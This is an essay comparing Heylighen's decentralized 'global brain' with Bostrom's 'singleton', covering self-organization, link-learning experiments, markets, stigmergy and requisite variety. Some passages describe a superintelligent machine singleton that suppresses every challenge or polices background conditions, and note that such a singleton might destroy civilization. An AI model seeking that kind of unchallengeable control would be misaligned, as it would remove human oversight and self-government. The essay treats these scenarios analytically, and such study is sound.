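# Global brain or singleton: two accounts of a unified planet, with and without a controller

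## Where the two ideas come from and what they share

The global brain and the singleton are two theories of how a planet's people and machines could come to act as one system. Systems theorists, chiefly in Brussels, developed the first; they study how order arises in nature and society without a planner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about risks to human survival, proposed the second. The theories differ over who, if anyone, would be in charge.

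Francis Heylighen works at the Free University of Brussels on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. In 2000 he wrote the now-standard definition of the global brain for Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*. He defined it as "the emerging intelligent network formed by all people on this planet", together with their computers and the links between them. On his account, this network processes information, solves problems and makes decisions much as a brain does, and "No person, organization or computer is in control of this system". People are parts of this brain rather than just users who consult a very large computer.

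In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. The agency could be a world parliament, a dictator, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

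Suppose a dangerous new virus appears. In Heylighen's picture, observers and sensors around the world feed infection counts into the network, software detects the trend, and the warning reaches the people and institutions that can act on it, who then decide whether to do so. Under a singleton, the top-level agency could close every border on the same day, and no government could refuse.

### Three terms from the global brain literature

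Heylighen defines self-organization in *The Science of Self-Organization and Adaptivity* as "the spontaneous creation of a globally coherent pattern out of local interactions". A path worn across a lawn between a bus stop and an office door is an everyday example. The first few walkers flatten some grass, the people behind them prefer the flattened strip, and within a month there is a path, usually a good one, that nobody planned.

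A superorganism is a system that works like an organism and whose parts are themselves organisms. In a beehive, for example, each bee is an animal, but the hive as a whole gathers food, regulates its temperature and defends itself. Heylighen extends the comparison to human society. Industry acts as a metabolism by taking in ores, oil and water, turning them into goods, moving the goods to where people want them and getting rid of the waste. The global brain would be the nervous system. About a decade after the FAQ, Heylighen conceded in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that humanity does not yet qualify as a superorganism, because people still compete with one another and some live off the cooperation of others without contributing.

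The third term, metasystem transition, comes from the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin. In Turchin's words, it happens when several systems "become integrated so that a new level of control emerges". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* gives his two steps, in which the original system multiplies and then something establishes control over the copies. For example, a baker who opens several more shops will at some point need an office to set the recipes, order flour for every branch and move staff around. The office is the new level because it controls the people who bake. In biology, the standard example is the step from single cells to bodies made of many cells. Turchin and Joslyn apply the same idea to the evolution of mind, which they describe as a series of levels, each controlling the one below. Control of position is movement, control of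 movement is the simple reflex, and so on up to human thinking and then culture, which is the control of thinking.

Heylighen calls the global brain a prime example of a metasystem transition, which by Turchin's definition brings a new level of control, yet he also holds that nobody controls the global brain. Both claims can be true only if control can exist without a controller. Heylighen thinks it can, and his usual model is the market, which *The Global Superorganism* (2007) treats as a distributed control system. When flour runs short, its price rises, bakers use less, millers grind more, and the shortage eases without anyone directing the process.

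### From the noosphere to an institute in Brussels

People have compared society to a body since antiquity. Herbert Spencer, the nineteenth-century British philosopher who developed the comparison at greatest length, saw one large difference, which was that an animal's consciousness is concentrated in a small part of its body, while a society's is "diffused throughout the aggregate". Heylighen credits Spencer with this insight and thinks he missed the idea of a global brain only because no worldwide information network existed yet.

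The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin supplied the mental side of the idea. He argued that after the biosphere comes the noosphere, a worldwide web of thought and communication that would eventually close into a "single thinking envelope" around the earth. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. H. G. Wells's "world brain" of 1938 was far more practical. It was a permanent encyclopaedia with a large staff who would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date and open to everyone, and Wells expected it to bring peace by "dissolving human conflict into unity". Of all the idea's precursors, it fits the later definition worst, because Wells wanted an institution to run it.

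Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title is a tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, replaced theology with evolution. He predicted that humans would join into a "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly. Five years later Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, coined the expression "global brain" and offered a numerical argument for it. A simple bacterium has roughly ten billion atoms, excluding water, and the human cortex has roughly ten billion nerve cells. Russell reasoned that new levels of organization seem to appear at about that number, which the human population was approaching.

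Russell's network consisted of people, with computers only connecting them. In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) described a network in which computers actively process information alongside people. They expected it to solve problems in a decentralized way and keep working through many disturbances, and they outlined how it could help manage crises such as the war in Bosnia. As a possible early sign of such a network, they cited RSA-129, a code-breaking problem that people had thought unsolvable until some students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries solved it.

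Mayer-Kress and Barczys also kept Russell's figure of ten billion, which Heylighen later dismissed as a coarse analogy because the brain has nearer a hundred billion neurons. His correction is slightly off, since they were counting only the cortex. But his deeper objection holds, that the number alone does not explain how or why anything new would emerge. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen similarly complained that none of the proposals he had read was clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems.

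Heylighen gave his own answer in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, a paper with his student Johan Bollen (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996). It proposed that the web should strengthen the links people follow often and weaken the ones they neglect, roughly as a brain does with its connections. They had tried this on a small web of randomly connected words, which developed into a meaningful network as users clicked through it. This made the global brain something people could try to build. In the same year Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which brought together most of the people then working on the idea, including Turchin, Russell and Mayer-Kress. The Global Brain Institute followed at Heylighen's university, with money from the foundation of the internet investor Yuri Milner, in January 2012 according to web3.lu (2013). CLEA, the Brussels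 research centre that houses the institute, still describes the internet as a growing "distributed intelligence for humanity".

### Where Bostrom's singleton came from

The singleton is a newer idea than the global brain and so far has a single author, Bostrom. He traces it to informal remarks he published in 2002, but it is at least four years older. Bostrom (1998), *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a mailing-list reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", bound only by physics and by standards it sets for itself.

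The 2002 remarks come at the end of an appendix to *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to human survival. Bostrom (2002) starts from the idea that machine minds, and human minds copied into computers, could reproduce almost instantly, which would greatly speed up evolution. Anyone who spent resources on "hobbies", meaning worthwhile activities that bring no competitive advantage, would lose ground to those who spent nothing on them. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not, and the protection would fail. The protection might last only if there were "only one independent agent" at the highest level of organization, which he called a singleton. The concept thus entered print as a way to stop competition from eroding what people value. Bostrom called his reasoning "a suggestive narrative" and did not claim to have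 proved that a singleton is necessary.

*What is a Singleton?*, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, separated the concept from that argument and made it a general tool for thinking about the future. It also made a more modest forecast. The "singleton thesis" of 1998 was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future", while the "singleton hypothesis" of 2006 was that one would form eventually, which Bostrom thought more likely true than not.

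### Distributed processing and distributed control

"Distributed" can mean two things, so the global brain and the singleton are not simply opposites, one spread out and the other centralized. Distributed processing means that many parts share the work, whoever directs them. Distributed control means that many parts set the goals and choose the actions, and none of them can overrule the rest.

A company's data centre distributes processing but not control. Thousands of machines may share one calculation, and if a few break down, the others can take over their work. The company still decides what the machines calculate and can stop them all at any time.

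Heylighen conflates being distributed with having no controller in his definition. He writes that nobody is in control of the network, then adds that its "thought" processes are spread over all its components, as if the second point established the first. But a superintelligent machine with hardware on every continent would also have its thinking spread over the planet, and it could still be a singleton.

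He does mean control as well, as another passage on the Principia Cybernetica Web page makes clear. One way to make the web learn from its users, he notes there, would be a huge central database that tracks every link and how often people follow it. Millions of people would still supply the information. Heylighen nevertheless expects such a database to be a short-term solution at best, because it fits poorly with a distributed, self-organizing system. (Search engines such as Google already kept similar databases when he wrote this. The short term has turned out to be long.)

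*Self-organization and Self-governance* argues that a system that directs its parts in the service of goals it has formed really does differ from a collection of parts each acting on its own. It rejects a growing presumption in philosophy and science that central control is only an appearance, useful for predicting behaviour, which self-organization will one day explain away. The difference may be hard to establish for a brain, but for a world order there is at least the practical test of asking who can overrule whom.

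### Common ground

Both accounts expect integration on a planetary scale. Heylighen thinks something like a global brain will probably evolve whether or not people want it, because those who join gain such an advantage that the rest have to follow. Bostrom points to the historical trend towards larger political units, citing Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*. Heylighen draws on the same book to argue that writing, money and law helped turn competition, in which one person's gain is another's loss, into cooperation from which both gain.

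They also agree that a unified planet could solve problems that separate states cannot. Heylighen writes that a global brain may be able to tackle global problems "that have eluded more traditional approaches", such as epidemics, pollution, global warming and poverty. Bostrom considers the ability to solve global coordination problems the one essential property that all singletons share, and he lists the arms race first among these problems.

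These lists have less in common than they seem to. Tracking an epidemic mostly requires getting information to the right people, and a better network helps with that. Better information may not end an arms race, because two states can both know that they would be better off disarmed and still keep arming if neither can count on the other to stop. Heylighen accepts that technology alone will not be enough and that people will still have to agree on policies. Bostrom worries about cases where they don't agree, or agree and then cheat.

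One question is whether the two accounts exclude each other, since Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that a global brain might count as one of his singletons. Another is what happens under each arrangement when people want incompatible things. Heylighen and Bollen asked in 1996 whether the interests of everyone on the web could merge into a "global good", and concluded that it seemed impossible to predict. The last question is whether each account implies keeping control of powerful AI systems in many hands or making sure that a single authority can restrain them all. Cadell Last, a theorist of the global brain, has criticised Bostrom directly on AI governance.

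## How a global brain would coordinate without a controller

Heylighen's view that control can exist without a controller depends on several mechanisms, some better supported by evidence than others. Markets and Wikipedia already coordinate millions of people. The proposed method for the web to learn from its users worked in an experiment with 150 words. Challenge propagation and offer networks, the most ambitious proposals, are still mostly models. The analogy with a brain suggested several of the mechanisms, but it isn't evidence that they work.

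Most accounts of a global brain share the principle of coordination that Heylighen describes in *The Global Brain*. In his account, people and devices discover connections and selectively reinforce them, so the network as a whole gets better at solving problems.

### Links that strengthen with use

Heylighen and Bollen proposed strengthening the web's well-used links and weakening its neglected ones. They adapted a rule from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that when two nerve cells fire at nearly the same time, the connection between them grows stronger. In their version, web pages take the place of nerve cells, and a visit to a page counts as its firing.

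Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, turned the idea into three rules. The frequency rule adds 1 to a link's weight each time someone follows it. The symmetry rule adds 0.3 to the link in the opposite direction, on the guess that relevance is usually mutual. When someone goes from A to B and then to C, the transitivity rule adds 0.5 to a direct link from A to C, creating a shortcut. Some shortcuts will be mistakes, so they gain less weight than links people follow. *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* gives the example of a person who goes from "cat" to "milk" to "cheese", though cats have little to do with cheese.

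Suppose a small health site has three pages, Fever, Flu and Vaccine, and all the links between them start at zero. Three readers go from Fever to Flu to Vaccine. The site now offers a direct link from Fever to Vaccine, and the next two readers take it.

| Link | Weight after three readers | Weight after five readers |
|---|---|---|
| Fever to Flu | 3 | 3 |
| Flu to Vaccine | 3 | 3 |
| Fever to Vaccine | 1.5 | 3.5 |
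| Flu to Fever | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Vaccine to Flu | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Vaccine to Fever | 0 | 0.6 |

The shortcut from Fever to Vaccine is now stronger than the link from Fever to Flu. If the site lists the strongest links first, the sixth reader will find Vaccine at the top of the Fever page, although no editor put it there.

Bollen and Heylighen tested their rules twice in 1995 on a web of the 150 most common English nouns, with one word per page. Each run drew over 600 volunteers, who made about ten clicks each. A visitor saw a word and a list of ten others, and picked the one most closely associated with it. At the start, "mind" led to random words such as "table", "party" and "wife". After 4,200 clicks, its strongest links were to "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The two runs had different visitors and different random starting links, and only the second used the symmetry rule. Even so, the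 groups of related words they produced overlapped by 76 percent. In the second run, at least six of the twenty strongest links began as suggestions from the symmetry or transitivity rules that visitors then chose.

The experiment also exposed a weakness. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, whose clicks gave them still more links, while words off the main routes got few visits and stayed badly connected. The symmetry rule eased the problem by giving people ways back out of the popular clusters, but a web that learns from traffic still learns little about the parts few people visit.

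In *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules more strictly by programming a simulated visitor with a fixed set of associations and having it train 20 networks with 3,000 clicks each. The finished networks correlated at 0.82 on average with the visitor's associations, and at 0.79 with one another. The rules can evidently recover a stable pattern from clicks alone. But this visitor was easier to learn from than real ones, because its associations never changed and no commercial motive influenced its clicks.

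The experiment also had a controller of sorts, because one program on one computer kept all the weights and its designers had chosen the three bonuses. (Unused links kept their weight and only dropped in the ranking.) For the real web, Bollen and Heylighen proposed that every server adjust its own links and tell other servers where its readers had come from, which would require a new common protocol. Their experiment showed that software can extract shared knowledge from many people's choices, but it did not test whether a network can do this with nobody in charge of the software.

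One common objection is that popular links will crowd out unusual ideas. Bollen and Heylighen answer that learned links only supplement the ones an author has made, and that specialised pages attract specialised readers, who go on to other specialised pages. This is a fair answer for researchers in quantum gravity, a group Principia Cybernetica Web mentions, because they have their own pages. It helps less when a minority and a majority read the same page, because both see the same ranked list and the majority's preferred links will tend to be at the top.

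### From associations to answers

Once a network has weighted links, software can use them to answer vague questions through a method called spreading activation. The program gives some starting words a quantity of "activation", which flows along each link in proportion to the link's strength. If a word receives activation through several links, the program adds the amounts together.

Suppose "paper" links to "office" with strength 0.7 and to "book" with 0.6, while "education" links to "school" with 0.8 and to "book" with 0.5. A user enters "paper" and "education", and each gets one unit of activation. "Office" then receives 0.7, "school" 0.8 and "book" 1.1. "Book" receives the most, although it is not the strongest link from either word. *Finding words through spreading activation* (Bollen, 1998) reports the same answer from the network that the volunteers had trained. In that network, "work",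 "room" and "building" together led to "office".

Recommendation systems apply a similar idea on a far larger scale. In collaborative filtering, software finds people whose past choices resemble yours and suggests what they liked, so people with minority tastes get a different list from the majority. Google's PageRank applies the principle to whole pages by giving a link more weight when it comes from a page that many others link to. Online shops and search engines have relied on such methods for decades, so they clearly work. They are also some of the best evidence that useful judgments can emerge from the choices of people who never confer. Yet control over these systems remains centralized, because Amazon and Google decide what their systems reward and can change it overnight.

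Deciding what to do also takes much more than finding a relevant word or product. Heylighen lists the "decider" among the functions a global brain would need. Its core task is to work out a sequence of actions that leads from a situation to a goal, and in 2007 he called this the hardest part to put on the network. One of his examples was a shopping program that finds the best price and places the order. Software can do that now, but it serves its user's goal, which does not show that the network has a goal of its own.

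### Work that prompts more work

The French entomologist Pierre Grassé coined the word stigmergy in 1959, from the Greek for "mark" and "work", to explain how termites build their mounds. In Heylighen's account in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web*, termites first drop mud more or less at random. They prefer to add to existing heaps, especially large ones, so a few heaps grow into columns. Because mud attracts more mud, nearby columns lean towards each other until they meet in an arch. Each termite responds to what others have left behind, without conferring with them.

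In stigmergy, agents coordinate by leaving traces in a shared environment, and these traces prompt others to act. Heylighen contrasts it with a committee, where only one person can speak at a time and people compete for status. If the committee splits into smaller groups, someone has to keep each group informed about the others. Unlike a spoken remark, a trace remains available to anyone who missed it at first.

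Web learning is stigmergic too, since each reader's clicks change the links that later readers see. Heylighen calls this quantitative stigmergy in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* and distinguishes it from qualitative stigmergy, in which people build new knowledge on one another's work. On Wikipedia, for example, someone writes two paragraphs about a local bridge, and a reader who knows when it opened adds the date. Another reader notices that the date has no source and tags it, which puts the article on a list of pages that need sources. Someone who enjoys finding sources sees it there. Nobody assigns these jobs. Heylighen argues in *Why is Open Access Development so Successful?* that such lists of unfinished work direct effort to where it is most useful, as a planner does in a firm and prices do in a market.

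Voluntary contribution is puzzling in standard economics, because contributors earn nothing and everyone else can enjoy the result without helping. Heylighen's explanation is that information is not used up. A million people can read an encyclopaedia article without leaving less for the next reader, so free riders do contributors no harm and the community has no need to punish them. Contributors also get corrections, practice and a reputation, which readers do not. This explanation is convincing for encyclopaedia articles and software, but it does not carry over to fish or clean water, where one person's use leaves less for others.

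Wikipedia has more leadership than the termites do. Its administrators can lock pages and block editors, and a foundation owns the servers. Linux, the free operating system that is Heylighen's other main case, has a founder, Linus Torvalds, who makes the final decisions about what goes into the official version of its core. These authorities have limited power because anyone may copy the articles or the code and start a rival project, but people could not leave a global brain in the same way. So Wikipedia is strong evidence that volunteers can divide up an enormous job without a manager, but much weaker evidence that a community can do without a final authority.

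### The market as a control loop

Prices guide people who never meet, much as termite mud guides termites. Heylighen models the market as a control system, drawing on the work of William Powers, an American control theorist. Powers explained behaviour as a continual effort to keep what an organism perceives close to what it wants. Like a thermostat, the organism compares the two, acts to reduce the difference, perceives the result and acts again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the deviation.

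Heylighen describes the market as a system that perceives prices and acts through production. Demand sets the system's goal, and because demand is the sum of what everyone wants to buy, no single person chooses that goal.

To see how the loop behaves, suppose that at a price of *p* buyers want 200 − 10*p* loaves a day and bakers supply 10*p*. Supply and demand balance at a price of 10, with 100 loaves sold. Then flour runs short, and bakers supply only 10*p* − 40. At the old price, buyers still want 100 loaves but bakers offer 60. Supply and demand balance again at a price of 12, where 200 − 10*p* equals 10*p* − 40, and bakers sell 80 loaves.

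Nobody in the market needs to solve that equation. Suppose the price changes each day by *k* times the shortage, where *k* measures how strongly sellers react. With *k* at 0.02, the shortage of 40 loaves raises the price by 0.8. The next day's shortage is 24 loaves, which raises the price by another 0.48, and the price keeps moving towards 12. Each extra unit of price cuts demand by 10 loaves and raises supply by 10, so the price's distance from 12 is multiplied by 1 − 20*k* each day. The distance shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 0.1.

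| *k* | Starting price | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 10.80 | 11.28 | 11.57 | Approaches 12 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Reaches 12 at once |
| 0.10 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 | Swings forever |
| 0.12 | 10 | 14.80 | 8.08 | 17.49 | Swings ever more widely |

Heylighen uses "friction" for whatever slows the movement of goods, money and information, and he observes that technology keeps reducing it. He expects this to benefit ordinary markets, since sellers who notice a shortage sooner and respond more strongly will correct it faster. The example supports this up to a *k* of 0.05. Beyond that, stronger reactions overshoot, and above 0.1 they drive the price away from balance. Whether less friction is safe therefore depends on whether it brings frequent small adjustments or large reactions to every signal.

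Heylighen warns about positive feedback, in which an action enlarges the deviation that caused it. In a speculative boom, people buy because prices are rising, and their buying makes prices rise further. If speculators in the bread market made demand rise by 30 loaves for each unit increase in price, while supply rose by 10, a price one unit above balance would create a shortage of 20 loaves and push the price higher still. The distance from balance would be multiplied each day by 1 + 20*k*. With *k* at 0.02, it would grow by 40 percent a day, and less friction would make it grow faster. Heylighen mentions proposals to restore some friction, such as a tax on international movements of capital. A tax that halved *k* would slow the growth to 20 percent a day but would not reverse it.

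Heylighen expects such instability to create pressure for new safeguards in the long run. When animals evolved a bloodstream, microbes could travel through the body more easily, and white blood cells evolved to deal with them. But evolution worked on many animals, some of which died of infection before this defence evolved, and there is only one global economy. Heylighen is optimistic only "if short-term catastrophes can be avoided".

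Of these mechanisms, the market has the longest record, and it does not depend on clever participants. Heylighen cites simulations by Gode and Sunder in which traders with "zero intelligence" still reached equilibrium quite quickly. But a market does depend on people keeping its rules. Heylighen suggests that markets failed to bring quick growth to the former Soviet states because these lacked enforceable contracts and fair play. Someone has to enforce contracts, so the market shows that nobody needs to set the price of bread, but not that nobody needs to be in charge. Prices also leave out costs that fall on outsiders, such as pollution.

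### Passing problems along

Prices work for things people can buy and sell. For everything else, Heylighen proposes challenge propagation, where a challenge is roughly any problem or opportunity that might move someone to act. In *Challenge Propagation towards a Theory of Distributed Intelligence and the Global Brain*, he follows one challenge as it travels among many people and machines, whereas theories of problem-solving usually follow one person working on many problems.

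Suppose a farmer finds unfamiliar spots on a maize crop and sends a photograph to a neighbour. The neighbour can't identify them and passes the photograph to an agronomist. The agronomist recognises a fungus but doesn't know which treatments are sold nearby, so asks a shop. Each person handles what they can and passes on the rest. Next time, the farmer goes straight to the agronomist, much as the readers of the health site went straight from Fever to Vaccine.

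The Brussels group has modeled this mathematically. Agents in the model have different needs, and the link between two of them strengthens only if the receiver benefits from what the other sends. In principle, this also deals with spam, since nobody benefits from receiving it. But people often can't tell whether a message has helped them. A soothing but false answer about the fungus would strengthen a link as much as a true one, at least until people saw the harvest and realized the answer was wrong.

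*Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014), by two members of the Global Brain Institute, describes a more elaborate version. In their scheme, agents that notice the same event form a temporary coalition, respond together and then disband. Each time they do so, they become more likely to team up again, which is Hebb's rule with agents in place of nerve cells. If the event stops recurring, the tendency fades. Coalitions that last can join larger coalitions, and so on up to the scale of a civilization. Veitas and Weinbaum do not want coalitions to be too durable, because permanent ones would leave fewer agents free to form new ones.

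The scheme does not explain how the members of a coalition agree on what to do, which is the step where a leader usually appears. Veitas and Weinbaum state that they have not specified the exact mechanisms by which agents join and coordinate. *Living Cognitive Society* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2016) extends the framework to global society but leaves "distributed social governance" for future research. Their work describes what coordination without a controller might look like but does not give a working example.

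Offer networks, an idea of Heylighen's co-founder Ben Goertzel, would match what people can give with what they want, without money. Suppose Ada can mend bicycles and wants piano lessons, Bea teaches piano and needs a translation, and Chen translates and has a broken bicycle. No two of them can trade, but all three can trade in a ring. Software would search everyone's offers for such rings. The search is hard because a thousand people could form over 332 million rings of three. One attraction of money is that Ada doesn't need to find a ring, since she can sell a repair to anyone and pay Bea with the proceeds.

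Hospitals already arrange kidney transplants in rings of this kind for patients whose willing donors are a poor match. They send their data to a central program that looks for the best combination. This shows that rings of exchange are practical, at least for a scarce and vital good, but the hospitals' rings use a coordinator. An entire economy of offer networks is still a proposal.

### Why a planet would need variety

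Heylighen also has a theoretical argument for leaving decisions to the parts. It starts from the law of requisite variety, formulated by the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, which holds that a controller needs as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance it must counter.

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should stay at 0. Every day a disturbance turns it by 0 to 7 steps, each equally likely. A controller with eight responses can always turn it back to 0. If the controller can only leave the dial alone or turn it back four steps, its best policy is to turn the dial back whenever it stands at 4 or higher. The dial then ends up somewhere from 0 to 3. No other pair of responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. Under any one response, different disturbances lead to different positions, so with two responses at most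 two disturbances can end in the same position, and eight disturbances need at least four positions.

The same sum is simpler in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Eight disturbances amount to 3 bits and two responses to 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain, or four outcomes. In general,

*H*(outcomes) ≥ *H*(disturbances) − *H*(responses),

where *H* is the variety in bits. The limit applies to situations like the dial, in which one response to different disturbances gives different results.

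Heylighen infers from this that the parts of a large system need autonomy. A head office directing every action would need at least as much variety as all its departments combined. A hospital's managers cannot follow every spill, so they should tell the cleaners which rooms must be clean, and how clean, and let them choose the method. He also cites the cybernetician Arvid Aulin's principle that the better the parts can manage their own work, the fewer layers of management the whole system needs.

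Diversity helps for a similar reason. Four teams that each know two responses have eight between them if none overlap, but only two if they all know the same pair. Heylighen points out that even ants do better when some wander off the established trails, since a colony that never explored would starve once the food on those trails ran out. He concludes that a planetary system should maximize its members' freedom to decide and the variety of their strategies. This is his reply to people who fear that a global brain would turn them into identical cells.

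Ashby's law does not by itself show that the parts of a system must be autonomous. It sets a minimum number of responses, whoever commands them. Four specialised teams under one general have the same eight responses as four independent teams. To argue for autonomy, Heylighen also needs the premise that people on the spot know things the centre cannot find out in time. That is often true of hospitals, and it was true of the Soviet planners, who, as he notes, could not work out how many shoes the population needed. But the premise depends on how well a particular centre can gather and process information, so a better centre would weaken it.

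More variety is not always better. A ninth response adds nothing to a dial with eight positions, and if all four teams turned the dial at once, they would undo one another's work. Variety helps only when the problem reaches a team that can deal with it and the other teams hold back, which requires some common rules. Heylighen accepts this and compares such rules to the traffic code. Drivers can go more or less where they like only because they all keep to the same side of the road.

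## What counts as a singleton, and whether a global brain would be one

Bostrom uses "singleton" for much more than world governments. A traffic code coordinates millions of drivers without putting any of them in charge, and he would call a similar code a singleton if it covered far more of life and nobody on Earth could get away with breaking it. A global brain could also be a singleton, but only if it acted coherently and could stop anyone who defied it. Most of the versions Heylighen describes could not be relied on to do either.

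### Two powers, many forms

In Bostrom's definition, the top-level agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has "effective control over major features of its domain", such as taxes and the division of territory. The threats include external ones, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if an independent space colony were close enough to challenge it. But two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

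A parliament, a dictator or a superintelligent machine could hold both powers. So could a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence.

Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all advanced individuals or cultures come to share essentially the same values. These values and everyone who holds them together form an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. In the other, a moral code spreads because it requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, the rest have a selfish reason to join.

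Bostrom doesn't model how such a code would spread, but simple arithmetic shows what it would take. Suppose a person loses 3 units a year by following the code and would gain 10 if everyone favoured them. If a share *s* of the population follows the code, a new follower gains 10*s* and loses 3, so joining is worthwhile once more than 30 percent have joined. Cheats, who pretend to follow the code and avoid the loss, make this harder. If followers recognize cheats only half the time, a cheat still gains 5*s*. An honest follower then gains only 5*s* more than a cheat, which outweighs the loss of 3 only once more than 60 percent have joined. If followers recognize fewer than 30 percent of cheats, a person does better by cheating even when everyone else is honest. This is why Bostrom makes the outcome depend on whether people can monitor and enforce compliance.

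Bostrom adds that a universal code is a singleton only if it prescribes enough to make world society as a whole act in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A worldwide rule against jumping queues, for example, would not do that.

The example of converged values is less convincing. Two parents who each care most about their own child share values in one sense but may still fight over the last dose of a medicine. People who want the same outcome can also get in each other's way, like two pedestrians who step to the same side to let each other pass. Converged values would produce a singleton only if people wanted the same state of the world and had some way to coordinate.

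### Why "centralized" describes only some singletons

Bostrom stresses that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it should do.

A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement. He also expects cryptography to hinder singletons that rely on "strong centralized control", which suggests that not all of them do.

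*Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss advanced AI, describes a permissive singleton as one that allows diverse forms of organization within strict limits. The entry also notes that a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might destroy one on coming to power. A singleton can therefore be tolerant, but the definition does not guarantee it.

Heylighen defends the global brain by arguing that it would leave people free to choose their own paths. That freedom may distinguish it from a dictatorship, but not from a singleton that enforces three rules and otherwise leaves people alone.

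### Control, coherence and the power to suppress

Calling the global brain decentralized and the singleton centralized conflates three questions. Is control distributed, so that no part can overrule the rest? Does the system pursue goals coherently, so that its actions in one place don't undo its actions in another? And can it suppress every challenge, including one from its strongest member?

Heylighen's definition of the global brain requires distributed control. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires coherent goals and the power to suppress challenges, but does not specify how control is arranged. Distributed control can coexist with the power to suppress every challenge. In a village where everyone shuns thieves, for example, the villagers can together overrule any one of them, even though no villager can overrule the rest.

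Today's internet standards closely resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing code, but they prescribe very little. TCP/IP sets out how computers communicate, and a computer that ignores it cannot exchange data with the others, so almost everyone complies without any police. Yet two armies at war can both use TCP/IP, and no standards body can stop a government from cutting its citizens off from the wider network.

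A world market without a state would have a goal of sorts, to satisfy demand, but it would pursue it coherently only in a narrow sense. In an arms race, for example, it would satisfy both sides' demand for weapons, even though each side would be buying them to offset the other's. The market also could not stop someone who preferred robbery to trade. Heylighen expects cheap transport and communication to produce global monopolies in some industries, so the market might not even keep control distributed.

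In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen distinguishes two senses of "global brain". In the narrow sense, it is an intelligent web that only gives advice, and in the wider sense, it is the whole global community interacting through the internet. The wider global brain could adopt binding rules, such as limits on carbon dioxide, and people would have to obey them as they obey national laws. Heylighen expects global integration to harmonize rules across countries, which would leave governments less freedom to set their own. He also writes that only the superorganism as a whole can exert general control over dealings among its parts, for instance by preventing trade in nuclear weapons.

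If such rules formed a coherent policy and bound every state, this version would be a singleton. But Heylighen relies on incentives instead of force to bring in countries that stay outside. A country that leaves the international community loses trade, technology and information and falls behind, so it has a growing incentive to return. One of his examples is North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, a few months before his paper appeared. Isolation made the country poor but did not stop the test, and a singleton must be able to prevent threats of that kind.

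An AI that only polices background conditions is easier to classify. It is a singleton because it can enforce its few goals against anyone, and it is not a global brain because a computer is in control. People living under it might find the difference hard to see, since they could have the same markets, elections and encyclopaedias as people in a world with no enforcer. The difference would show if someone tried to build a forbidden weapon. The attempt would fail under the AI, while without an enforcer the outcome would depend on whether enough people noticed and agreed to act.

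A dictator who rules one country is not a singleton, since other countries can resist, but a world dictator with both of Bostrom's powers would be. But central command does not guarantee coherence. Heylighen follows Turchin, a cybernetician and Soviet dissident, in arguing that the Soviet economy lacked feedback. Planners issued orders with little regard for what happened when people carried them out. A world dictator could be impossible to overthrow and still run industries that worked against one another. For Bostrom's purposes, the regime would need only enough coherence to solve global coordination problems.

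| Case | Is control distributed? | Does the whole pursue goals coherently? | Can it suppress every challenge? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's internet standards | Mostly | No | No | No |
| World market without a state | Yes, unless monopolies form | Only in matching supply to demand | No | No |
| Global brain that enforces harmonized rules | Yes, if members do the enforcing | Perhaps, on matters the rules cover | Only if the rules bind the strongest members | Possibly |
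| AI that polices background conditions | Only on matters it leaves alone | Yes, on a few matters | Yes | Yes |
| World dictatorship | No | Not always | Yes | Yes, if coherent enough |

### What Heylighen grants to central institutions

Somebody has to enforce harmonized rules, and Heylighen gives central institutions a larger role in this than his definition of the global brain suggests. Markets are his main example. An entire industry often causes a speculative bubble or pollutes a river, so replacing one firm does not fix the problem. Heylighen concludes that only an outside system can steer the market, namely a government that imposes regulations, taxes or subsidies on all participants.

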